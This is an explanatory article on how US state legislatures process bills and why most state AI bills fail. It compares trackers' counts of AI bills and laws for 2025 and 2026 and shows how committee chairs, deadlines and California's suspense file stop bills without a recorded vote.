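# Why most state AI bills stall, and what procedure reveals about their fate

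## How a bill moves through a state legislature

Each US state has a legislature that makes law by passing bills, which are the written texts of proposed laws. Every state legislature except Nebraska's has two chambers, a senate and a larger chamber that most states call the house and a few call the assembly. Both must pass the same text before it goes to the governor. State legislators introduce more than 100,000 bills a year, according to *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018). A growing share concern artificial intelligence (AI). An AI bill is a state bill that some tracker, an organization that collects and sorts legislation, counts as concerning AI. Trackers differ widely in what they count.

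Most bills fail, many without a recorded vote to reject them. This happens easily because, at most steps, one person can stop a bill or time can run out.

AI bills vary widely in what they require. Frontier model bills place safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models, who typically must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Algorithmic discrimination bills govern automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. Chatbot bills require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, or set protections for children and for people who mention suicide. Deepfake bills restrict realistic fabricated images, audio and video, especially sexual images and election material. Other bills govern the state's own use of AI, for instance by requiring agencies to list the systems they run.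 The mildest bills create a commission or task force, or require a report, and place no duties on companies. When an amendment or a later bill replaces real duties with one of these measures, the result is called a study substitute.

### The path, step by step

Eidelman and colleagues describe a bill's path as largely similar from state to state. *The Advocate's Guide to the Hawaii State Legislature* (2025) breaks Hawaii's version into twelve steps. Beck, Chu and colleagues wrote it for the Public Access Room, a nonpartisan office that helps residents follow bills.

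A senator or representative introduces a bill by filing it with the clerk of their chamber, who gives it a number. Hawaii accepts new bills only in the opening days of its yearly session, in January. The chamber then holds a first reading. A reading is a vote of the whole chamber, and Hawaii's constitution requires three in each chamber, on separate days, but every bill passes the first. Bills are screened out earlier, when legislators decide which ones to file, and some states force that choice by limiting the number each member may file. According to CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2023), a column from the Council of State Governments, Indiana allows each House member ten bills in odd-numbered years and five in even ones.

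The bill then goes to one or more committees, each of which must approve it in turn. Chamber leaders make this referral in Hawaii, and a rules committee makes it in California, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. Referral requires no vote of the chamber. It cannot kill a bill outright, but it can make passage harder, because a bill referred to three committees has more deadlines to meet than a bill referred to one.

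The committee's chair then decides whether to schedule a hearing, a public meeting where residents, companies and agencies can testify. In most states, this is the first point at which one person can end a bill without a vote. Once a Hawaii bill reaches its first committee, Beck and colleagues write, its fate "is in that chair's hands." The Minnesota Legislature says its chairs may refuse a hearing because they lack time or want to wait for a federal action, a court case or a report. They may also oppose the bill or expect the committee to vote it down.

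After a hearing, the committee can pass the bill, pass it with amendments or vote it down. In Hawaii it can also defer the bill, which means taking no action, and a deferred bill dies. A bill also dies if the committee approves it but does not report it to the chamber by the deadline. Bills that cost the state money usually face a money committee as well, with the same powers. Ordinary members' one remedy is to force a bill out of committee. In Hawaii, a third of a chamber can vote to recall a bill twenty days after its referral to a committee. In South Dakota, according to CSG Midwest, a third of a chamber can "smoke out" a stalled bill and send it to the floor.

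In floor action, the full chamber considers a bill after committee. Defeating a bill at this stage takes a vote if the bill reaches the calendar, which in some states is a separate step. The Washington State Legislature's *How a Bill Becomes a Law* describes a rules committee that first decides whether to move a bill along and then whether to schedule it for a second reading. The committee may also "take no action." Hawaii holds most of its floor debate at third reading, after the last committee, and members must have the exact text for 48 hours before they vote.

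A bill that passes third reading goes to the other chamber. It must get there by a deadline called crossover, and a bill that misses the deadline stops without any vote against it. In the second chamber, the sequence starts again under new chairs. A bill referred to two committees in each chamber must therefore get past four chairs, any one of whom can end it by leaving it off an agenda.

If the second chamber passes the bill unchanged, it goes to the governor. If the second chamber amends it, the first chamber must either accept the changes, which many states call concurrence, or refuse them. A refusal usually sends the bill to a conference committee, where members of both chambers negotiate a single text. If they don't agree, the bill fails, according to a Hawaii State Legislature newsletter (2026), so again no one has to vote it down. If they agree, both chambers vote on the negotiated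 text without amending it.

The governor can sign the bill, veto it or do nothing. In Hawaii and California, a bill becomes law if the governor does nothing. The Minnesota House of Representatives notes that in several other states inaction can kill a bill, a power called the pocket veto. Hawaii's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or it can amend the bill to meet the governor's objections. The amended bill dies unless the governor signs it within ten days.

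The effective date, usually set in the bill's final section, is the day the law starts to apply. Some bills take effect on approval, and others take effect later to give agencies time to prepare. Hawaii committees also use the effective date as a bargaining device, writing in placeholders such as July 1, 3000.

### Companion bills and the two-year clock

Sponsors often file a companion bill, a matching bill in the other chamber. In Hawaii, the two bills start with identical wording but different numbers, then move and change independently. Only one has to reach the governor. Beck and colleagues explain that if one bill gets stuck in a committee, the other may arrive there later, when the members have already found a compromise. A reader who finds an AI bill dead should therefore look for its companion before concluding that the proposal has failed.

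The end of a year's session can either pause a bill or kill it. Hawaii's legislature runs on a two-year cycle that begins in odd-numbered years, and a bill that has not passed in the first year carries over to the second and resumes where it stopped. The final adjournment of a session is called sine die, Latin for "without a day." In the second year, it kills every bill the legislature has not passed, and a sponsor who wants to continue must introduce a new one. Carry-over can have conditions. In California, a bill left from the first year must pass its first house by January 31 of the second, according to *How the Three-Part California Legislative Session Works* (2022) in the business magazine CSQ.

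Only some states carry unfinished bills over from one year's session to the next. MultiState's *2027 Legislative Session Dates*, which despite its title charts the 2026 sessions, marks 27 states where bills carried from 2025 into 2026 or will carry from 2026 into 2027, although the summary above the chart counts only 23. Carry-over affects any count of dead bills, because a New York bill that stalled in June 2025 could still be taken up in 2026, while a Colorado bill that stalled that spring could not.

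### Where the states differ

The table gives the calendar for seven states with prominent AI bills. The dates and carry-over information come from MultiState. The last column comes from the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Volume of Drafting Requests and State Workflow Processes* (2024), a staff memorandum covering all fifty states.

| State | Regular session, 2026 | Crossover deadline | Carry-over | Must every bill get a hearing? |
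|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Jan 5 – Sept 1 | May 29 | 2025 to 2026 | No |
| Colorado | Jan 14 – May 13 | March 20 | None | Yes |
| Connecticut | Feb 4 – May 6 | None listed | None | No |
| Hawaii | Jan 21 – May 8 | March 12 | 2025 to 2026 | No |
| Illinois | Jan 14 – May 31 | April 17 | 2025 to 2026 | No |
| New York | Jan 7 – June 5 | None listed | 2025 to 2026 | No |
| Virginia | Jan 14 – March 14 | Feb 17 | 2026 to 2027 | No |

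Session length varies widely by state. New Mexico's 2026 session lasted 30 days, while Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions* counts nine legislatures that meet throughout the year and four, in Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas, that hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Official end dates can also mislead. For example, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) lists New York as meeting all year in its *2026 Legislative Session Calendar* (2026). Session length also seems to affect how often the second chamber passes bills sent by the first. Brown and Garlick (2023) found a strong link between the two, but only modest evidence that ideological distance between the chambers matters.

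Colorado differs from the other states in the last column. The North Dakota memorandum lists it among 21 states that require a hearing on every bill, and Colorado's constitution also requires a committee vote on the merits. North Dakota goes further and sends every bill to the floor, whatever the committee recommends.

Nebraska has had a single chamber since 1937, so its bills have no companion bills, don't cross over to a second chamber and don't go to a conference committee. The Nebraska Legislature's *Inside Our Nation's Only Unicameral* (2026) says that George Norris, the US senator who led the campaign for the change, objected to conference committees in particular, because Nebraska's met in secret and could be swayed by lobbyists. In place of a second chamber, the 49 senators take each bill through three floor stages, and they can't amend it during the last. Every bill gets a public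 hearing, but the committee can choose not to act on it afterward.

In California most bills do get a hearing, but they can stall later and less visibly in the appropriations committees, which estimate what a bill will cost. Under the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure*, a bill goes to a holding list called the suspense file if it would have a fiscal impact of $50,000 or more in a single year on the state's general fund or on private funds. The threshold for special funds is $150,000, and both sums are small for a government the size of California's. According to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*, each committee rapidly announces the fate of hundreds of bills twice a year, and the chairs typically do not explain in public why they held some back.

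In New York, some of the bargaining over a bill happens after it passes. The governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature pass a second one, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (Reinvent Albany, 2023) gives an invented example. The legislature passes a bill cutting a campaign contribution limit from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes it but wants to avoid the embarrassment of a veto, so she signs it in return for a promise of a new bill setting the limit at $12,000. The governor, the leaders of both chambers and the sponsors negotiate chapter amendments in private. As far as Reinvent Albany, a watchdog group, knows, the deal is only a handshake agreement, though the group had never heard of a chapter amendment failing. Most pass between January and March, and until then the original text is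 the law. The version of an AI bill that passes in June may therefore differ from the one companies have to obey a year later.

Hawaii relies heavily on conference committees. When the second chamber amends a bill, Beck and colleagues call disagreement "the usual path." In California, the chambers rarely convene a conference committee, according to Micheli's *How a Bill Becomes Law* (2023). On one Hawaii deadline day, lawmakers had 162 bills to settle in 60 conference meetings, according to *Hawaii lawmakers scurry to advance flurry of bills past key deadline*, a news story on a state senator's website. The Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau's *What is a Conference Committee?* explains that bills with financial implications and bills without them usually have separate final deadlines.

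### Reading a bill's public record

Hawaii's legislature gives each bill a status page with its referrals, votes, committee reports and every version of its text. HB marks a bill that began in the House and SB one that began in the Senate, and this prefix stays the same when the bill moves to the other chamber. Labels after the bill number identify the version. Each time the Senate amends the text, it produces a new Senate draft (SD 1, SD 2 and so on). House amendments produce House drafts (HD), and a conference committee produces a conference draft (CD).

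Beck and colleagues use an imaginary bill, SB145, to show how a bill's label changes as it is amended. After one Senate amendment it becomes SB145 SD1, and after another, SB145 SD2. A House amendment makes it SB145 SD2 HD1, and conference makes it SB145 SD2 HD1 CD1. Real bills are labeled the same way. On April 29, 2026, the Hawaii House of Representatives' *Supplemental Calendar #1* (2026) listed S.B. No. 2140, S.D. 1, H.D. 2, C.D. 1, a bill on county labor standards. The Senate had amended it once and the House twice, and a conference committee had agreed on a final text, which still needed 48 hours' notice and a last vote in each chamber.

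The numbers in labels such as SD1 count changed versions of the text. A committee that passes a bill without amendment does not change the label, so SD1 on a bill with two Senate referrals may mean that one committee made no changes or that the second has not yet acted. The label also does not show how large a change was. To find that out, a reader needs the committee report, which summarizes the amendments, and the bill text, where drafters bracket and strike through words they would delete from existing law and underline words they would add. The title does not help, because it must stay the same throughout and drafters often keep it broad on purpose.

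The status page shows a bill's companion only if the introducers have told the clerks about it, and many have not, so Beck and colleagues advise searching for other bills with the same title or description. First lateral is the deadline for a bill to reach its last committee in the first chamber, and first decking is the deadline for it to leave that committee with a floor vote scheduled. Second lateral and second decking are the equivalent deadlines in the other chamber.

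New York marks amended versions with a letter, so a bill number ending in B is the third printing of the text. A chapter amendment, however, has its own bill number, so someone who reads only the original bill's record will miss it. The governor's signing memo usually describes the amendment only in general terms.

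## How many state AI bills become law

About one state AI bill in eight became law in 2025, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a full-year report by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. Legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills and states enacted 144, or 12%. For 2024, MultiState counted 634 bills and 99 laws, or 16%. The share fell because the number of bills nearly doubled while the number of laws rose by less than half.

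Other trackers put the 2025 share between 9% and 21%, mostly because they define an AI bill differently. MultiState's definition, given in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, includes study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition. The AI Law Lab at Vanderbilt University tracks a similarly broad set of bills, drawn mainly from LegiScan, a service that collects state legislative records. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, an article for the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, used the Vanderbilt database and found 219 signed laws among 1,065 bills. NCSL counted 1,033 AI bills for the year, and Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* (2025) reports that 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 of the measures NCSL tracked.

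Two privacy organizations count far fewer bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect private companies that build or use AI, and leaves out criminal statutes, elections, housing and public education. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) has a narrower list, limited to bills that apply to private organizations generally, not to a single industry. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts laws instead, and reports 159 for 2025 in its *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025).

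| Tracker, 2025 | Bills | Laws | Share | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, in Winters and Weiland | 1,065 | 219 | 21% | August |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | 12% | Year-end |
| IAPP, in Winters and Weiland | 56 | 6 | 11% | July |
| NCSL, in Cato Institute | 1,033 | About 100 | About 10% | Late 2025 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 | 9.5% | Early fall |
| NYU, in Brennen and colleagues | – | 159 | – | Year-end |

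Vanderbilt counted 75 more laws than MultiState did, from fewer bills and with four months left in the year. The most likely reason is that Vanderbilt's database includes many bills that mention AI only in passing. Budgets and other large bills like these usually become law regardless of what they say about AI, which raises Vanderbilt's count.

The Future of Privacy Forum's low figure has a different cause. The forum counted measures on the government's own use of AI among its 210 bills but not among its 20 laws. In the supplement to that report, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) show that 76% of the 210 bills, or 160, placed obligations on industry. Dividing the 20 laws by those 160 bills gives a rate of 12.5%, almost the same as MultiState's. The comparison is rough, because a few of the 20 laws place hardly any duties on anyone. Arkansas's law, for instance, settles who owns AI-generated content.

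### The 2026 count so far

No tracker seems to have published a year-end total for 2026 by the start of December. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives the best partial figure, 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. Brennen, who directs the NYU center, thinks federal pressure may have kept some states from acting. The calendar also explains part of the drop, since Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota enacted AI laws in 2025 but held no regular session in 2026. They could account for four of the ten states missing from the 2026 count.

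NCSL's tracker listed just over 800 bills on March 20, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), and eventually grew to 1,263 measures in 48 states, according to a column in the Hawaii news site Civil Beat (2026). A copy of MultiState's tracker page on Longterm Wiki (2026) shows that it already had 1,561 bills in March, almost twice NCSL's count that month.

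More laws have followed since July, above all in California, whose session ran to the end of August. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September the governor had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits and had many more awaiting his decision. In 2025 NYU's total grew by 38 between July and December. The same growth in 2026 would bring it to about 147, or 12% of NCSL's 1,263 measures, compared with 15% in 2025 (159 laws and 1,033 bills). These percentages are poor estimates of the true share because the laws and bills were counted by different organizations, but the share of AI bills that become law has probably fallen for a second year.

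### What distorts a pass rate

Hawaii's HB 2502 failed, but most of its policy became law through another bill. Introduced on January 28, 2026, it would have required chatbot companies to tell users that they were not talking to a human, refer suicidal users to crisis services, and limit what a chatbot could say to minors. House leaders referred it to three committees. The first, on economic development and technology, amended it and passed it 7–0. The last recorded action, five days later, was its referral to the second committee, and Civil Beat's *HB 2502* (2026), a page in the site's bill database, marks it "Failed." The same year, Hawaii enacted a Senate bill, SB 3001, that also requires disclosure, self-harm protocols and protections for minors. A tracker that lists both bills records one success in two, although the legislature enacted most of what HB 2502 proposed.

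Companion bills systematically lower the enactment rate because usually only one bill in each pair can become law. If every AI bill had a companion, MultiState's 12% would mean that 24% of proposals succeeded. The true share of proposals that succeeded is somewhere between 12% and 24%, and finding it would require matching the bills by hand.

Pending bills cause a second problem. On November 21, 2025, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) listed 136 laws from 1,136 bills. Six weeks later, the firm's count was 144 laws from 1,208 bills. That change is small, but bills carried over to the next year can change the figures far more. A New York bill that stalled in 2025 and passes in 2026 counts as a failure in the 2025 figures. It may then count as a law in the 2026 figures without having been counted as a 2026 introduction.

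Early counts can also overstate how many bills become law. Nine of the 20 bills that the Future of Privacy Forum counted as successes had passed both chambers in California or New York but still awaited the governor's decision. California's governor later vetoed one of them, AB 1064, on children's use of chatbots.

Legislators also move text in and out of bills. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) describes an Arizona bill and a Connecticut bill that became law only after legislators struck their AI provisions, which would have restricted insurers' use of AI to review claims for care. A tracker that labeled them AI bills in January and didn't update the labels would wrongly count both as AI laws. In 2025, New York put its rules for AI companions in the state budget. Any separate bill proposing the same rules would count as a failure,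 even though the rules became law.

Finally, a pass rate gives a study committee the same weight as a mandate. MultiState sorted its 144 laws for 2025 by what they require:

- 67 (46%) restrict deepfakes
- 28 (20%) place mandates on private companies that develop or use AI
- 27 (19%) contain no mandates at all
- 22 (15%) bind only the public sector

Of the year's 1,208 AI bills, 28 became laws of the kind that AI companies lobby over. Most of the bills never proposed to regulate companies, so the success rate for those that did should be calculated from a smaller total. Gluck and colleagues judged that only 30% of NCSL's bills placed obligations on industry. If the same held for MultiState's list, about 360 bills would have proposed such obligations and roughly 8% of them would have become law. This estimate depends on how the bills are classified. NCSL itself tagged 589 of its 2025 bills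 as private-sector bills, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), about twice as many as Gluck and colleagues found.

### Do AI bills die more often than other bills?

Published passage rates for bills of all kinds differ as much as the AI trackers' figures do. MultiState says less than 15% of state bills become law on average. Eidelman and colleagues' 2018 study of more than a million bills puts the average at over 30% and found that 41% reached the floor. Fewer than 15% of bills reached the floor in New Jersey and Massachusetts, compared with about 75% in Colorado and Arkansas.

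Both averages can be right, because they may be averages of different things. *2026 State Session Recap Report* (Van Erven, 2026), from the legislative data company FiscalNote, lists the number of bills introduced and enacted in every state and the District of Columbia, using two-year totals where bills carry over. In total, about 19,800 of 122,600 bills became law, or 16%. The average of the 51 separate rates, which counts Wyoming as much as New York, is 28%. The first figure is lower because a few legislatures introduce a very large number of bills and enact few of them. New York enacted 1,428 of 16,078, and Massachusetts had enacted 178 of 9,957 with its session still open.

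MultiState's 12% for AI bills is a little below the pooled figure of 16%, and Vanderbilt's 21% is a little above it. Neither comparison is fair, because AI bills are spread across the states differently from other bills. New York and Illinois, which pass 9% and 8% of all their bills, had the most AI bills in the Vanderbilt database. Winters and Weiland found that 136 of 448 AI bills (30%) became law in states that Donald Trump won in 2024, compared with 83 of 617 (13%) in the remaining states. Republican legislators could be writing AI bills that are easier to pass, or it could equally be that legislatures such as Utah's and North Dakota's, which enact over half of all bills introduced, treat AI bills like any others.

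A better test is to take one state at a time and ask how many AI laws its ordinary rate would predict.

- **Texas.** The state enacts 16.6% of its bills. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, looked at the five most common AI subjects in 2025 and found 41 Texas bills, of which more than a quarter passed. The ordinary rate predicts seven laws. The state-by-state tallies in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) add up to eleven.
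- **New York.** Jamison and Palacios Figueroa found 76 bills in the same subjects and write that "relatively few" passed. At New York's 8.9%, seven would be normal, so a short list of laws there says little about AI.
- **Colorado.** The state enacts about 70% of its bills. CAID (2026), a tracker of Colorado's AI legislation, counts 38 bills with AI as their main subject since 2021, and 13 laws. Nine of the 38 were new in 2026 and may still have been pending. Without them the rate is at most 45%, and the ordinary rate would have predicted about 20 laws.

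Chance could explain the Texas surplus but is much less likely to explain the Colorado shortfall, so in at least one state AI bills do seem to fail more often than other bills. Still, the state appears to matter more than the topic, since an AI bill in Colorado was several times as likely to become law as the average New York bill.

Van Erven's data by topic are consistent with this. In the 15 states that enacted the most laws, the share of bills that passed ranged from 20% for trade to 36% for agriculture, and the share for "digital" bills, which include AI and privacy, was within that range. Van Erven concludes that comparatively few digital bills have become law. The number is small (203 laws, or 2.1% of the total), but a passage rate of at least 20% is ordinary for these states. The digital figures miss a good deal of AI legislation, because California is not among the 15 states and the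 report classifies an AI bill about hiring as employment.

Nobody seems to have published the data needed to tell whether AI bills stall because of their subject. The data set would list every AI bill in a state and match each with other bills from the same session, chamber and committee, whose sponsors belong to the same party and hold similar rank. It would count a companion pair once, follow carried-over bills to the end of the second year, and record whether the AI provisions survived in the final text. Researchers' statistical models for predicting passage could supply the expected rate for each bill. If AI bills still passed less often than expected, something about the subject would be holding them back. MultiState attributes the low share of AI bills that became law in 2025 to disagreement among legislators and pushback from industry. Both are real, but the firm's own figure for all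 bills is under 15%, so they can explain only a small difference between that and the 12% rate for AI bills.

### Which subjects passed

Rates by subject vary more than the overall rates do. The first three rows below come from MultiState's August 2025 count, when several legislatures were still in session. The chatbot row compares the laws Brennen counted with the bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

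| Subject | Bills | Laws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, 2025 | 301 | 68 | 23% |
| State government's use of AI, 2025 | 64 | 13 | 20% |
| Health care, 2025 | 83 | 9 | 11% |
| Chatbots, 2026 | About 126 | 14 by July 1 | 11% |
| Comprehensive algorithmic discrimination, 2025 | Dozens | 0 | 0% |

MultiState had counted 1,080 bills in all by then, and fewer than 11% had become law. If its categories do not overlap, fewer than 30 of the 632 bills outside the first three rows became law, a rate below 5%. These counts also depend on how bills are sorted. The University of Florida team, working from NCSL's list, put only 64 bills under biometrics and deepfakes combined, while MultiState counted 301 on deepfakes alone.

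**Chatbots and child safety.** Chatbots were the most active AI subject of 2026. California and New York had passed companion chatbot laws in 2025, and by July 2026 six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control had passed similar ones. Most require a warning that the chatbot is not human and some protection against self-harm and sexual content. Republican-backed bills more often require age verification and parental oversight. The 14 laws came from about 126 bills, which is an ordinary rate, so chatbot laws are numerous mainly because legislators filed so many chatbot bills.

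The laws vary widely. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents startups, notes that Oregon's SB 1546 lets individuals sue, while Tennessee's SB 1700 commissions a study of chatbot regulation.

States passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026, according to Brennen, including in Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington. Under Colorado's law, group data produced by AI can't be an insurer's only ground for refusing coverage, and when an AI system recommends a refusal, a qualified human must decide the case. Similar bills failed in Hawaii.

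NYU counts data center laws separately from AI laws. States had enacted 28 by July 1, 2026, compared with 27 a year earlier. For about 15 years, such laws had mostly given data centers tax breaks, but many of the new ones protect other customers from higher electricity bills, require disclosure or roll back the tax breaks. Bills to pause construction did worse. Legislators proposed them in at least 11 states, and two legislatures passed one. Maine's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's was still awaiting the governor's decision in July.

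All of the dozens of comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination failed in 2025, which Brennen and colleagues call one of the year's most notable and surprising developments. It is less surprising given how few state AI bills pass. If two dozen bills each had an independent 12% chance of passing, all of them would fail about one time in twenty. These bills were not independent, since they borrowed from each other and met the same opponents, which made it more likely that all would fail. The evidence from 2026 is stronger. Colorado, the one state with a broad law in place, replaced it with a much weaker one in May. New York's Senate passed a comprehensive bill and sent it to the Assembly in June, while Hawaii's bills never left committee.

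**Frontier models.** Few legislators have introduced frontier model bills, but an unusual share of the states that considered one now have a law. The Future of Privacy Forum found such bills in five states in 2025: California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Rhode Island. California's and New York's passed that year. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds yearly outside audits. By October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted three states with laws in force or on the books. Connecticut adopted only one part of this approach, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. Five states are too few for a meaningful rate, and the share depends on the cutoff date, with two of five in December 2025 and three of five a year later.

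## How committees and deadlines stop bills without a vote

Legislators rarely vote a bill down. Of the 2,403 bills that died in California's two-year session ending in 2024, only 25 failed because a majority voted no, according to Local News Matters' *Disappearing bills* (2024), which draws on a vote database kept by the newsroom CalMatters. CalMatters (2024) counted another 18 that legislators voted down, agreed to reconsider and never took up again, and 27 that failed because too few members voted. More than 2,300 died without a recorded vote rejecting them.

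Even on a roll call, members can help defeat a bill without voting no. A California bill needs a majority of all members, present or not, so staying silent has the same effect as voting against it. LAist reports that legislators call this "laying off" a bill. In one year, the average Democrat voted "no" fewer than nine times in about 2,200 opportunities and missed close to 100 votes. State Senator Tom Umberg said in CBS News' *Using new AI, grieving moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill* that abstaining is sometimes a polite no and sometimes a way to kill a bill without taking a recorded position.

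Bills that come up for a vote nearly always pass. Local News Matters reports that the legislature sent 2,252 bills to the governor in those two years and that he vetoed 189, more than seven times as many as legislators voted down. The leaders of both chambers replied that most proposals get long public discussion, often in several hearings. But a bill's fate usually depends on whether it gets onto an agenda, and that decision comes before any public vote.

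### Hearing denial and deferral

A committee chair can stop a bill by not scheduling a hearing, even when the bill has strong support elsewhere in the legislature. In 2023, both chambers in Hawaii unanimously approved versions of a bill to stop the governor and mayors from shutting down electronic media in an emergency, a power that might extend to text messages and social media. The bill died in conference. Richard Wiens, an editor at Civil Beat, reports that a year later, committee chairs had not scheduled hearings for its successor, SB 2173, or the House companion, and both were about to expire. HB 2707, which would have required a hearing for every bill, was also about to expire without a hearing.

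The 2026 session produced similar cases. Fukumoto (2026), a former Hawaii House member who writes for Civil Beat, describes a bill to set up public financing of elections that passed the Senate unanimously but never got a House hearing. Another bill, to lower the blood-alcohol limit for drivers to 0.05%, passed the Senate and then the House transportation committee, where the vote was unanimous. But the House judiciary committee did not hear it, and the proposal failed for a sixth consecutive year.

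Unlike a bill denied a hearing, a deferred bill has at least been taken up by a committee. Hawaii's two broad bills on algorithmic decisions ended in deferral in 2026. HB 2500 would have required companies that build decision systems to give information to the businesses using them and to the people affected, who could also have corrected their data. In some circumstances, the builder and the user would have shared liability when the system broke the law. According to *HB 2500* (2026), on the bill-tracking site Legilist, House leaders referred the bill to three committees, and the first, on economic development and technology, recommended deferral on February 6. SB 2967 would have required impact assessments for high-risk systems and given people a right to appeal to a human. The Senate's labor and technology committee deferred it on February 11, according to Legilist's *SB 2967* (2026).

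The committee considered HB 2500, so lack of room on the agenda can't explain the bill's death. In the same session, it passed HB 2502, the chatbot bill. Its members evidently preferred HB 2502, but their reasons aren't in the record. They may have disliked HB 2500's liability rule or wanted to see what Colorado would do with its own law first. Neither bill could carry over, because 2026 was the second year of Hawaii's legislative cycle.

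### How referrals and deadlines add up

Hawaii's first lateral deadline applies only to bills with more than one referral, so its effect can be arbitrary. In 2024, the state's Campaign Spending Commission proposed two campaign finance measures, and legislators filed each in both chambers. As the deadline approached, Wiens found that none of the four bills had a hearing scheduled. The House versions were about to die because they still had to go through several committees, while the Senate versions stayed alive because each had only one.

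Each additional committee also makes a bill more likely to stall. Suppose each chair gives a certain kind of bill a hearing and a favorable vote 60% of the time. A bill with one referral then gets out of its first chamber's committees 60% of the time, while a bill with three referrals does so only about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The real gap is probably smaller, because chairs in the same chamber often share the same view of a bill, so approval by one makes approval by the next more likely.

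In the first days of a session, leaders decide how many committees to refer a bill to, so this number is one of the earliest public clues to the bill's chances. But it is hard to interpret. Leaders may refer a bill to three committees because they want it to fail, or because it covers technology, consumer protection and the courts, as HB 2500 did.

### The money committee as a second gate

Most Hawaii bills must also pass a money committee, whether or not they spend anything. Of the 3,172 bills introduced in 2025, leaders initially referred 2,141, or 67%, to House Finance or Senate Ways and Means, according to Wiens. Chairs can later ask to change referrals, so the final number may differ a little. The share was nearly equal in the two chambers and about the same as in the previous two-year legislature.

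Many of these bills appropriated no money. SB 307 would have confirmed that people may record the police in public with their phones. The Senate passed it unanimously without sending it to Ways and Means. House leaders referred it to three committees. Two approved it, but it died when Finance never scheduled a hearing. Finance also let two proposed constitutional amendments from the Senate expire, one of them on whether blank ballots should count as no votes. A House bill to stop candidates from spending campaign money on tickets to each other's fundraisers died there too, though it involved no state money.

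Legislators defend these referrals by defining fiscal impact broadly. David Tarnas, who chairs the House judiciary committee, told Wiens that it includes added work for state employees and costs that might arise in later years. House Speaker Nadine Nakamura said that even a study could lead to major spending. By that definition, nearly every AI bill has a fiscal impact, since someone has to write the rules and investigate complaints. Yet HB 2500, which would have had the attorney general do both, was referred to three committees that did not include Finance. Nakamura had said in 2025 that House leaders were trying to refer bills more carefully, which may explain the omission. Another possible explanation is that leaders apply the definition only when they want to.

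A money referral also has consequences much later, because the money chairs can refuse to release a bill from conference.

### California's suspense file

California's appropriations committees hold costly bills on the suspense file, with a threshold of $150,000 in the Assembly and $50,000 in general fund costs in the Senate, according to *Legislature's Appropriations Committees hold critical suspense hearings* (2026) from CSBA, the state's school boards association. While a bill waits, committee staff may negotiate amendments with its author, according to Szigeti's *Final Suspense Hearings Clear the Way for End-of-Session Action* (2026). KQED reported in 2022 that legislative leaders settle the outcomes in private and that most bills get no debate or public vote at the hearing.

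On August 13, 2026, the committees cleared their files for the last time in the two-year session. CSBA counted 566 bills in the Senate committee and 293 in the Assembly's. The *Legislative Update* from CSAC, the association of California counties, gives a total of 854 and reports that the committees held about a quarter of them. A bill held that day died because no fiscal hearings remained before the session ended on August 31.

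A committee can hold a bill without recording a vote on that decision. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *SENATE Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 3, 2026* (2026) shows a 7–0 vote to place AB 53, on conservation land for Native American tribes, on the suspense file. Ten days later, the committee's *SENATE Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 13, 2026* (2026) lists the bill as "Held in Committee and under submission" with no vote count, though it gives counts for bills that passed that day. The August 3 vote was the committee's only recorded vote on AB 53 that month.

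About 25 of the measures concerned AI, judging mainly by their subject lines. The committees held six of them, according to the Senate results and the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026).

| Held on August 13, 2026 | Subject | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| SB 833 | AI systems in critical infrastructure | Assembly |
| SB 1106 | Agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own | Assembly |
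| SB 1146 | Health-related digital replicas of people | Assembly |
| SCR 82 | A workgroup on the use of AI | Assembly |
| AB 412 | Copyrighted material in AI training data | Senate |
| AB 2545 | A report on AI's effect on the labor force | Senate |

Six of 25 is 24%, about the same as the share for all bills, so the committees do not seem to have singled out AI. They held SCR 82 and AB 2545, which would have produced only a workgroup and a report, but passed several bills that put duties on companies. These included SB 947, on employers' use of automated decision systems, and AB 1883, on workplace surveillance, both of which CSBA opposed. A fiscal committee might reasonably make these choices, since the state pays for a report while employers pay most of the cost of complying with a mandate. But the other four held bills were more ambitious, and the results list no reasons for any of them.

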